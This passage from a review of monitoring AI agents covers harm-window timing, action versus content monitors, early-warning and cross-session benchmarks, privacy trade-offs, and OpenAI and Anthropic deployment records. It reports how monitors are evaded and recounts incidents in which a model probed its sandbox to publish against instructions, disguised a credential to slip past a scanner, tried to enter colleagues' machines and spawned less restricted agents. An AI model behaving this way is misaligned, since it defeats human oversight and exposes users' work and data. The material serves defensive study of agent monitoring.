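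The researchers marked a harm window in the harmful trajectories, running from when the agent first commits to doing something harmful until it carries out the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside the window. Half of the windows last at most ten messages for decomposition attacks and at most two for injections.

In one of the decomposition trajectories, a user leads an agent through a phishing fraud that uses a fake email to get a company's employees to reveal their passwords. The trajectory has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent first looks up public information about the company, drafts the email (message 14) and opens an account to send it from. Nobody has received anything yet, so the window has not opened. It opens at message 25, when the agent says it will send the email to employees. The agent then collects the passwords that come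 back and logs in as an employee. The window closes at message 68, when the agent sends the company's financial data to the attacker.

A first flag at message 14 would count as too early, and one at message 67 as on time. But the earlier flag would be far better for the employees, because by message 67 the agent has already stolen and used their passwords. In the pathway model, drafting the email is preparation, the stage at which threat assessors hope to step in. The timing score therefore measures whether a flag coincides with harmful conduct, and a monitor can get full credit for a flag that comes too late to prevent much of the damage.

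The table shows results for six of the monitors, all using the language model Gemma 4. The last two columns give the share of harmful trajectories in which the first flag fell inside the window, with the monitor allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless trajectories. A dash means the monitor couldn't stay within that limit.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection | First flag in window, decomposition | First flag in window, injection |
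|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| Everything so far | The overall intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | — |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.985 | 43% | 95% |
| Quotations selected from everything so far | How suspicious the agent's conduct is | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |
| User messages and tool results so far (Chen and colleagues' basic prompt) | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 0.51 | 14% | — |
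| Everything so far (the same prompt, adapted) | The agent's latest action | 0.91 | 0.85 | 34% | 62% |

Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did well on decomposition attacks but performed close to chance on injections. When both versions had the full history, switching from content to the agent's current action raised the AUC on injections from 0.52 to 0.985 and barely changed the result for decomposition. Across the nine models that ran both versions, the AUC on injections ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 for content and from 0.81 to 0.99 for actions, so the improvement was not limited to Gemma.

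However, the design of the test accounts for much of this difference. Every injection trajectory contains the planted instruction, even the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. The content monitor with the full history gave 63% of the harmless trajectories the highest possible score. It had often found real malicious text, but the benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. A company that wanted to remove planted instructions before its agents read them would count the same flags as correct. The 0.52 therefore shows that content is a poor guide to whether an agent obeyed an injection, not that filters fail to find injections.

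The guard models again did worse outside the subjects they were built for. Llama Guard 4, for example, had an AUC of 0.91 on decomposition attacks and 0.80 on injections. Pramod and colleagues replaced its list of forbidden categories with one written for the benchmark, but its result on injections stayed the same. They point out that no category on such lists describes an assistant following an instruction that its user never gave.

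### What a monitor judges and how much it sees

Advice to monitor an agent's course of action instead of its inputs combines two separate choices: whether to judge content or actions, and how much of the history to show the monitor. Chen and colleagues' monitor uses a long history to judge content, while a rule against requests to unfamiliar addresses applies to an action without using any history.

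The benchmark can separate the effect of seeing the full history from the effect of judging actions instead of content. When a monitor that judges actions sees the full history instead of only the current message, its AUC rises by about 0.05 on decomposition attacks and 0.06 on injections. When a monitor that already has the full history judges actions instead of content, its AUC rises by 0.46 on injections but barely changes on decomposition attacks, falling by 0.01.

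In a decomposition attack, the agent does what the user asks, so the user's requests and the agent's actions provide the same evidence. But an agent may ignore an instruction planted by an injection attack, and only its actions show whether it followed the instruction.

Pramod and colleagues don't report results for a monitor that judges the content of a single message, which would be the closest equivalent of an ordinary input filter. Their results show that judging actions is better for telling whether an agent has misbehaved, but not how much an ordinary filter would catch or how much it would add to an action monitor.

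The difference in timing on decomposition attacks is also smaller than it appears in the table. The content monitor scores every message, including the user's, and often raises its first flag on the request just before the agent commits to harm, one message outside the window. When the researchers counted only its scores for the agent's own messages, the share of first flags inside the window rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that judges actions. The earlier flag would probably be more useful in practice, since the agent wouldn't yet have acted.

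### Early alarms and refusals

On decomposition attacks, the monitors that judge actions placed their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of harmful trajectories. Most of the other first flags came too early, and very few came late.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data. When they instead set the threshold beforehand using separate harmless trajectories, the share for the action monitor with the full history fell from 43% to 21%. Its first flag came too early in 74% of the harmful trajectories.

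The researchers then examined 21 early flags, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window's labelled start was a little late. One had no good reason. The sample is small, but it suggests that most early flags respond to actual preparation or harm.

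Early flags are less useful the more often harmless sessions contain the same signs, as when an agent drafts a fake phishing email for a company's security training. Allowing one false alarm in ten harmless trajectories is already generous when the harm is rare. With a limit of 2%, three of the main monitors had no usable threshold in five of the six monitor-attack combinations.

Monitors also flag agents that refuse to do harm. In one group of 548 trajectories, each matches a harmful trajectory until the agent's first harmful commitment, at which point the agent refuses. With most models, monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these trajectories because they had already reacted to the preparation. The content monitor with the full history flagged 82% to 99% with nearly every model, and it usually gave the refusal a score of at least 8 out of 10 for malicious intent. When an agent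 refuses because a series of requests looks like fraud, this monitor apparently treats the refusal as confirmation of fraud.

If the monitor's job is to stop the agent from causing harm, flagging a refusal is a mistake that takes up a reviewer's time. But the user in these trajectories tried to get help with something harmful, and a company might well want to know that. A monitor for catching misbehaving agents should therefore treat the same refusal differently from a monitor for finding dangerous users.

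### When more history hurts

Gemma's action monitor caught 78% of decomposition attacks at the 10% allowance without the full history and 94% with it. The full history also made the monitor more likely to flag an agent that went on to refuse. At the first harmful commitment, Gemma flagged 28% of the refusals with the current message alone and 47% with the full history. For another model, Qwen3.6, the figures were 28% and 36%.

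Including the full history had a mixed effect on timing. With thresholds fixed beforehand, Gemma without any history placed its first flag inside the window in 33% of harmful trajectories, compared with 21% with the full history. With Qwen3.6, the full history raised the share slightly, from 36% to 40%. Suspicious material early in a session may lead a monitor to treat later, innocent steps as part of a plot.

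Rereading everything also takes more computation as a session grows. A monitor that rereads the whole session after every step processes the equivalent of 820 steps of text during a 40-step job and about 125,000 during a 500-step job. Storing the results of earlier reading can reduce this computation but doesn't eliminate it.

A monitor can read less if it is given only selected parts of the history. In *How Does Information Access Affect LLM Monitors' Ability to Detect Sabotage?* (2026), Rauno Arike and colleagues found that monitors often perform better with less information, and proposed having one model extract relevant passages and another judge them. In Pramod and colleagues' version, the first model extracts at least five quotations, and the second receives only these and the original task.

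This helped Gemma, which placed 50% of its first flags inside the window, up from 43%, and flagged fewer refusals, with no loss in AUC. It didn't help Qwen3.6, whose AUC on decomposition attacks fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The second model can't judge anything the first one left out, so the method depends on how well the first one chooses what to include.

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked agents built on nine language models to carry out malicious jobs on a Linux computer, such as disabling its firewall. Other language models acted as monitors and caught 77% of the malicious jobs on average. Detection improved by up to 13% when the monitor first summarised each interaction and then combined the summaries into a report on the whole session.

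The measure counts only the share of malicious jobs a monitor catches, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. Some of the improvement from summaries could therefore come from monitors flagging more jobs overall, which might also cause more false alarms on ordinary work.

Tian and colleagues also give an example of why a monitor needs context to judge actions. An agent copies a user's pictures into another folder, which could be an ordinary backup or the first step in stealing them. A monitor given only the commands judged them harmless, while one also given the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning recognised the theft. But the user had openly said in the instruction that the copying was for an unauthorised transfer, so the second monitor may have relied more on the input than on the agent's conduct. This is a reason to let an action monitor read the inputs, even if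 its job is to judge the actions.

Having the monitor reason at greater length is less promising. When Pramod and colleagues told Qwen3.6 to reason step by step using Chen and colleagues' prompts, it wrote 38 to 113 times as much text and its AUC on decomposition attacks fell slightly. Gemma's AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04. In Wang and colleagues' test of agents' mistakes, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse at detecting risky trajectories with a large reasoning budget than with none.

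### How far artificial trajectories can be trusted

Most of these experiments on agents use invented sessions. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, Gemma 4 wrote both the agent's messages and the tool outputs for the decomposition attacks. For the injections, it started from the openings of recorded agent runs and wrote the rest. Gemma was also given the attacker's goal when it wrote the decomposition sessions, so they might contain hints that a real session wouldn't.

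To test whether the harmful trajectories were easier to flag because their writer knew the goal, the researchers had Gemma rewrite 50 of them without knowing it. The content monitor with the full history flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewrites, so knowledge of the goal doesn't seem to explain its success. Other artificial patterns could still make the harmful trajectories easier to recognise, and more rewriting by the same model would not remove them all.

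Another weakness of the timing results is that a language model, Claude Opus 5, decided where each decomposition attack first became harmful. When a model from a different developer labelled 40 of the same trajectories, it chose the same message in 27. A monitor can therefore miss a window by a message or two simply because the two labelling models would have disagreed. Allowing four extra messages before the window raised the share of first flags that counted as on time by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors compared.

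The trajectories are also fixed, so an attacker can't respond to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues partly tested this by having a language model reword recorded attacks that a monitor had caught, without changing the agent's harmful actions. At most 5 of 40 reworded attacks got past the monitor in any version of the test.

Attackers do much better when the agent can choose its actions with the monitor in mind. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 collection of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors. A monitor using Claude Opus 4.6, set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, missed 20 of the attacks in all ten attempts.

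## Experiments on early warning and on linking separate sessions

Threat assessors believe that an observer can often recognise where someone's actions are heading before anyone gets hurt, and that somebody has to combine the signs that different people have noticed. Both ideas are easier to test on AI agents than on people, because researchers can produce thousands of harmful trajectories, cut them off at any step and split them across any number of accounts.

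### Predicting the ending from the early steps

The most direct test of early warning is *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 paired trajectories from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. One example, about PhD admissions, includes publishing the criteria, revising the scoring rubric's weights and discussing how well applicants fit with staff. Each step is normal, but together they set up the selection of candidates with ties to particular professors.

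GPT-5-mini wrote the trajectories, which come in pairs with the same situation and task. In one trajectory of each pair, the agent also pursues a hidden unethical objective. The researchers replaced giveaway phrases in the first drafts, such as "presented as", with neutral wording. The monitor receives the situation, the task and the steps before the first openly unethical one. This is a stricter test than the harm window, which credits flags raised after the agent has committed itself to harm.

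People did well on a sample of these trajectories, with an average F1 of 0.907 out of 1. That figure probably overstates how well people do, because the researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who each judged nine in ten trajectories correctly and made unrelated mistakes would have an alpha of about 0.64. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since the same preparations can lead to either outcome.

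The table shows how five language models did as monitors. Flagging every trajectory would give an F1 of 0.67.

| Monitor | F1, all steps before the unethical act | F1, first 40% of those steps | Recall, all steps | Precision if 8% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 0.26 | 86% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | Not reported | 69% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.80 | 0.27 | 73% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.18 | 68% | 45% |
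| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.46 | 0.05 | 38% | 90% |

Several models could often predict the ending from all the preparatory steps, but not from the first 40% of them. A low F1 at that point may be acceptable, because a monitor that flags nothing until it has enough evidence scores worse than one that flags everything. *Divergent Paths* (2026) similarly argues that a useful predictor of whether agents will complete their tasks has to abstain while the signal is still missing. GPT-4o was an exception, with an F1 that rose from 0.61 with all the steps to 0.79 with the first 40%. Less evidence shouldn't make prediction easier, so this result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

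The 8% in the last column is the approximate share of malicious requests in chatbot traffic, which the researchers use as a stand-in for the unknown share of misbehaving agents. They looked for a recall of at least 75% and a precision of at least 70%, and no model in the table achieved both. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, but the share of sessions that are harmful may be much lower than 8%. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless trajectories could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.3%. If that monitor had GPT-5.4's recall and 1 in 1,000 sessions were harmful, its precision could be as low as 19%.

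Letting the models reason before answering usually lowered their F1. Their reasoning in missed cases showed that they often trusted formal procedures or judged each step in isolation. But reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 45% to 83%, while its recall fell from 68% to 55%. A company with few harmful sessions might prefer that trade-off. Qwen3-30B's recall fell from 73% to 48% without any gain in precision.

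Other experiments also suggest that much of the evidence arrives late. In *JANUS* (2026), attacks succeeded 28% of the time on average when a guard model saw only the first quarter of each run, and 7% when it saw the whole run. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested on agents' mistakes scored 80 out of 100 on complete runs but 64 on partial ones, even though the unsafe partial runs included the first risky action.

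### When the type of task does the predicting

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) forecasts violations from a risk level that mostly rises as an agent reads more sensitive data and uses more powerful tools. Its monitor looks up how often agents at the same risk level and on the same type of task went on to commit a violation within a given number of steps. In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless runs.

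The type of task could account for nearly all of this apparently strong support for a pathway model of agents. All 100 of the communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. Flagging every communication or data-handling task before it began would be closer to profiling than to following what the agent does, yet it would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless runs.

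The same rules were used to set the risk level and to define what counted as a violation. They couldn't account for the content of an email, for example, so an agent that had read customer records and then sent a properly anonymised summary could still count as a violator.

### Reading a model's internal states

A monitor may contain useful evidence that doesn't appear in its verdict. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested this with pairs of trajectories that had identical messages and actions and differed only in a tool's description. In one pair, an agent passes a user's password to a login tool. The safe version's description names the two inputs as the username and password, while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without explanation, so nothing shows which should receive the password.

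The verdicts of three guard models ranked these pairs no better than chance. But a simple calculation on the guard models' internal activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and up to 98% when it used activations from general-purpose models. The signal was strongest in the models' middle layers and weaker near the end, where a model produces its answer.

Jiao and Anderson therefore built TACIT, a detector that uses the activations at one middle layer of a language model. The model processes the record of a trajectory, and TACIT turns the model's activations into a weighted score between 0 and 1. The researchers learn the weights from labelled trajectories without changing the model. The model is separate from the agent, so TACIT can also monitor agents whose own activations are inaccessible. TACIT scores a trajectory in about 40 milliseconds because it doesn't write out a verdict.

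The researchers tested TACIT on six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories, covering prompt injections, privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and harmful requests. They averaged the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories. The simplest version scored 81 out of 100 and a version combining several layers scored 86, compared with 62 for the best guard model. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the layered version scored 66, against 61 for the guard model. Much of TACIT's advantage therefore seems to come from learning what unsafe trajectories look like in each benchmark.

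All those scores are for complete trajectories. The evidence on early warning consists of two unsafe trajectories that the researchers revealed piece by piece. In one, a user asks for a note about a budget, and the note contains a planted instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger. TACIT's score was 0.31 after the request and 0.98 when the agent searched for the note, well before the email. The user had asked for this search, so unless the score already took the returned note into account, nothing harmful had yet appeared in the trajectory.

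In the other trajectory, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. The score was already 0.81 after the patient's request. With the usual threshold of 0.5, TACIT would have stopped the agent before it did anything, so it was in effect screening the input rather than the agent's conduct.

An agent given the same request might have refused or asked a doctor first. Jiao and Anderson point out that the same evidence appears in trajectories that end in a refusal, so it is hard to avoid stopping an agent that was about to do the right thing. They didn't measure how often this would happen. One remedy they discuss is to tolerate higher scores early in a task and become stricter later, which involves the same trade-off as raising the limit in a sequential test.

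### Attacks divided among sessions

A monitor that is good at recognising early steps can still miss an attack if it sees only one piece of it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. The group's software divided the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the group's operators told Claude they worked for security companies testing defences.

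According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Researchers who later studied distributed attacks say Anthropic recognised the campaign by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic doesn't specify how much this contributed to the first alarm. The detection came too late to prevent the successful break-ins.

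Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much it helps to link one user's sessions. Experts first list the components that an attack needs. A language model then reads what the agent produced in each session and records any components it finds. The system combines these records across sessions and flags a user who has collected enough of the components for any one attack. It ignores the user's stated reasons, which are easy to invent.

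In 336 scenarios involving two kinds of harm, judging sessions separately caught 45% of the attacks, while joining them caught 75%. Precision was about 95% in both cases. If half of the scenarios were attacks, however, joining sessions raised the false positive rate from 1.8% to 3.6%, so investigators would have more harmless users to clear.

The method also has no way to lower suspicion. A web developer who builds a login page in March and writes code for sending emails in June keeps both ticks indefinitely. Most of the harmless conversations in the test came from general chatbot traffic, which probably includes few such developers.

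A monitor doesn't necessarily do best when it reads every session in full. The hardest test in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) used 26 attacks, many rewritten so that each session looked harmless on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 13 of them when it read all the messages in order, and 19 when it read only a selection of up to 50 messages. With the selection, false alarms on difficult harmless cases also fell from 7 of 14 to 3. These numbers are small, but they suggest that signs of an attack can get lost among ordinary work.

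Reading the full record caught five attacks that checking each session separately missed, but it missed six that the separate checks caught. A company that links sessions therefore has reason to keep checking them individually.

### A monitor that remembers across accounts

Linking one user's sessions doesn't help if the attacker opens a new account for each task. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts. The monitor is stateful, meaning it keeps evidence from earlier activity and adds to it.

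When a request arrives, an ordinary monitor reads it with the rest of its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A second program converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of conversations, which is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation. If a centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new one.

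Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The system escalates a request if the request's own score is high or if the cluster contains several moderately suspicious entries from other sessions. A second monitor then reads the request alongside the most suspicious related entries and decides whether to refuse it. In the experiments, a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, served as both monitors with different instructions, so the benefit came from the additional evidence rather than a more capable model.

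The researchers tested this on hacking exercises that a supervising model had divided among agents in separate accounts. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that were divided within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. The researchers then mixed the distributed attacks into harmless traffic, mostly recordings of coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the system refused any harmful request in it.

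| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |

The stateful monitor also acted sooner. In one comparison with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the researchers' measure of harmful steps before detection fell from 37 to 25, or by about 30%. Missed attacks count at their full length, so some of this improvement comes from catching attacks that the ordinary monitor missed. The system rarely called the second monitor, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

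Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this clearly because it uses different false positive rates for the two levels of traffic. A plausible reason is that more traffic contains more harmless conversations that resemble pieces of an attack and take up space in the same clusters.

False refusals are already a problem at the levels tested. One simulated stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.5%, the system would refuse about 400 harmless conversations, more than the number of harmful ones. An AI company's real traffic may contain thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one.

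Six people then tried to defeat successive versions of the monitor over two months. They could see its scores and clusters, which a real attacker usually couldn't. Changing the vocabulary sometimes scattered an attack among neighbouring clusters, so the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters. Ambiguous entries also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt in different accounts.

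### What counts as escalation

During these attempts, the stateful monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Activity within the same conversation had less effect. The flagging rate rose only over the first few thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

One interpretation is that persistence across separate occasions is a better warning sign than a long conversation. This would fit the finding about repeated contact in the royal family study. Someone debugging a program may spend hours asking about the same fault, so the hundredth question adds little evidence of harmful intent, but starting again in new accounts after refusals is harder to explain innocently.

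But Brown and colleagues had partly built this pattern into the system. They instructed the second monitor to treat repetition within a session as weaker evidence than corroboration from different sessions, and their escalation rule also checks for evidence from other sessions. They would have to repeat the test with neutral instructions to find out how much of the pattern comes from the attacks themselves.

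The experiment also provides evidence about the amount of related activity, but not about whether that activity became more serious. Ten similar attempts in ten accounts show persistence, while a move from gathering information to stealing passwords would be closer to the escalation that the pathway model describes. A monitor could look for both persistence and escalation.

### Privacy and mistaken links

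A monitor that links sessions has to keep some information about people who have done nothing wrong, because it isn't yet clear which fragments will matter, whereas a monitor that judges each session separately can discard its record when the session ends. The stateful monitor keeps excerpts of suspicious conversations and passes them to a second monitor when someone else makes a similar request. These excerpts could include business secrets, medical questions or unpublished research, and anyone who broke into the store would find the most sensitive-looking conversations already separated from the rest.

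Linking sessions by similarity can also make one person's access depend on what strangers did. If thirty students on a security course worked on the same exercise from their own accounts, their requests would resemble one another and look mildly suspicious, much like an attack divided among thirty accounts. The harmless traffic in Brown and colleagues' test came mainly from ordinary coding and web tasks, so its false positive rate is little evidence of how often groups like this would be flagged.

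Linking by identity has a different weakness, which is that several people can share the same identifiers. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details, device fingerprints or IP addresses could connect an attacker's multiple accounts. But an office may share one payment card, a family may share a laptop, and everyone in a university building may appear to use the same IP address. These methods also link the accounts of the people using an agent, so they leave open whether the agent itself has a lasting identity.

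Such mistakes matter a great deal if suspicion can only increase. Suppose an attack needs five components, and each appears in the legitimate work of 5% of users. If the components are independent, the chance that one harmless user produces all five is about 3 in 10 million. If the system treats 100 harmless users in an office as one person because they share an address, the chance that their combined record contains all five components and gets flagged is about 97%.

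A company can reduce these risks by storing Isak and Dressman's list of ticks, which reveals less than full conversations would, and by looking more closely at each account linked by a shared address instead of banning them all. Deleting records after a few days would limit both the damage from a leak and the number of accidental matches, but an attacker could then escape detection by waiting a week between steps.

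## Records from AI agents in real use

Researchers who build a benchmark know which sessions are harmful because they designed them that way. A company whose agents do real work has only the sessions its monitors flagged, the complaints from its users, and a far larger number of sessions that nobody has examined. Its records are good evidence of what agents do outside staged tests, but weaker evidence of how much its monitors miss.

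### A model that kept trying

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published an account of what went wrong when its staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was capable enough to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

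In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules ask entrants to submit through GitHub, a public code-hosting site. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to cut it off from outside systems. It found one and published its entry. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

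In another case, the model found that other systems had solved the problem it was working on and tried to get their private solutions. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not detect it.

OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The scanner was vulnerable to this, but a monitor could have caught the model by reading a single message, because the model had openly written, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. Publishing the contest entry also broke an explicit instruction in one step, which a monitor could have detected by comparing the action with the user's request. In that case, following the whole session would mainly have given a chance to intervene earlier. The model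 spent an hour probing its own sandbox before anything became public, and a monitor that detected the probing could have paused it.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had been worse at this in long sessions. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. The new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

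To test the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second agent with fewer restrictions than the job needed. In another, it explored other machines under its user's control and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to colleagues. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out first.

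The last two cases were minor partly by luck. If the colleagues' machines had been accessible, or the command had run, people could have lost work or had their files exposed. What the agent attempted matters more for judging a monitor than whether it succeeded.

A test this small also can't measure the monitor's miss rate precisely. If the replays had contained 20 serious misbehaviours and the monitor had caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI had also chosen the replayed situations from failures it already knew about, and those failures had shaped the new safeguards. The test was a sensible check before staff got the model back, but it is weak evidence about kinds of misbehaviour nobody had yet seen.

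OpenAI gave no false positive rate, though it called the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. It observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. This is encouraging, but the new monitor was one of OpenAI's main ways of detecting circumvention, so any cases the monitor missed may have gone unnoticed.

### Monitoring all of a company's agents

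Before it published this account, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a monitor using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, covered 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past checks, trying to upload files to the public internet, and calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, but it found no sabotage or scheming.

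Thirty minutes is fast enough to interrupt an hour-long search for a hole in a sandbox, but far too slow to stop the password theft in the billing example. Only a monitor that can pause the session itself would stop that theft. The unmonitored 0.1% of traffic also deserves more attention than its size suggests, because it came mostly from unusual or local setups, which may lack other standard protections too.

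*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the multi-layer system that OpenAI had by October. The first layer is a set of activation probes, which score a model's internal activations much as TACIT does. A language model then reviews the activity, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. People respond to the findings.

Running a cheap check first saves money, as it does in Anthropic's chatbot filters. But if each layer examines only what the previous one passed on, the system's recall can't exceed that of its first layer. Even an excellent investigating agent can't catch a problem in a session that the probes didn't flag.

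OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors (red-teaming). It also tries to avoid giving agents an incentive to hide their actions. If a developer trained an agent to avoid alarms, the number of alerts would fall whether the agent learned to behave well or to do the same things less visibly.

Some of the findings are now public. Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes six reports that OpenAI released in September, including cases of models acting without authorisation or evading oversight. Reports like these help show what a monitor should look for, but because they are case studies, they can't show how often agents misbehave or how many cases the monitors missed.

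### Checking each action before it runs

Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor that its customers use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode works.

Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check. The classifier checks almost every other action, such as a shell command or web request, before it runs. It checks one action at a time, but it is also given the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate input screen scans those results for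 planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent when it finds something suspicious.

When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the test of real misbehaviour. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This is further evidence that an action monitor needs to see the user's request.

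The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons at more length about the calls the first one flagged. This cuts the false positive rate to 0.4%, but raises the share of real dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

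Those real cases are 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

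The 0.4% false positive rate applies to each action, so false alarms add up over a long session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, correct or not. A false alarm does little harm, though, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. This simple way of accumulating evidence is suited to catching an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three consecutive actions all triggering one would be about 1 in 16 million. But an agent will probably try something similar after the classifier wrongly blocks it, so false alarms will come in runs. The count also leaves out any attempt the classifier misses.

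Checking actions one at a time works best when a single command can do the damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent in the company's own work that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs). The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, without needing a long history.

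### People approve almost everything

Auto mode replaces a person who clicks "approve", so its error rates are mainly useful when compared with that person's. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

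The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project. But their refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Having people check as well would have helped very little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They did better on the commands that auto mode blocked, refusing about 15%, so the testers and auto mode seem to have had trouble recognizing some of the same dangers.

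These results also matter for OpenAI's trajectory monitor, because it leaves the decision about a paused session to the user. Users may look at pauses less carefully if they see ten a day rather than one a week. People may also be better at judging plans than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of the permission requests, although many of the rejected plans are probably just unhelpful.

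Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. Another language model graded the harm.

### Miss rates depend on the test

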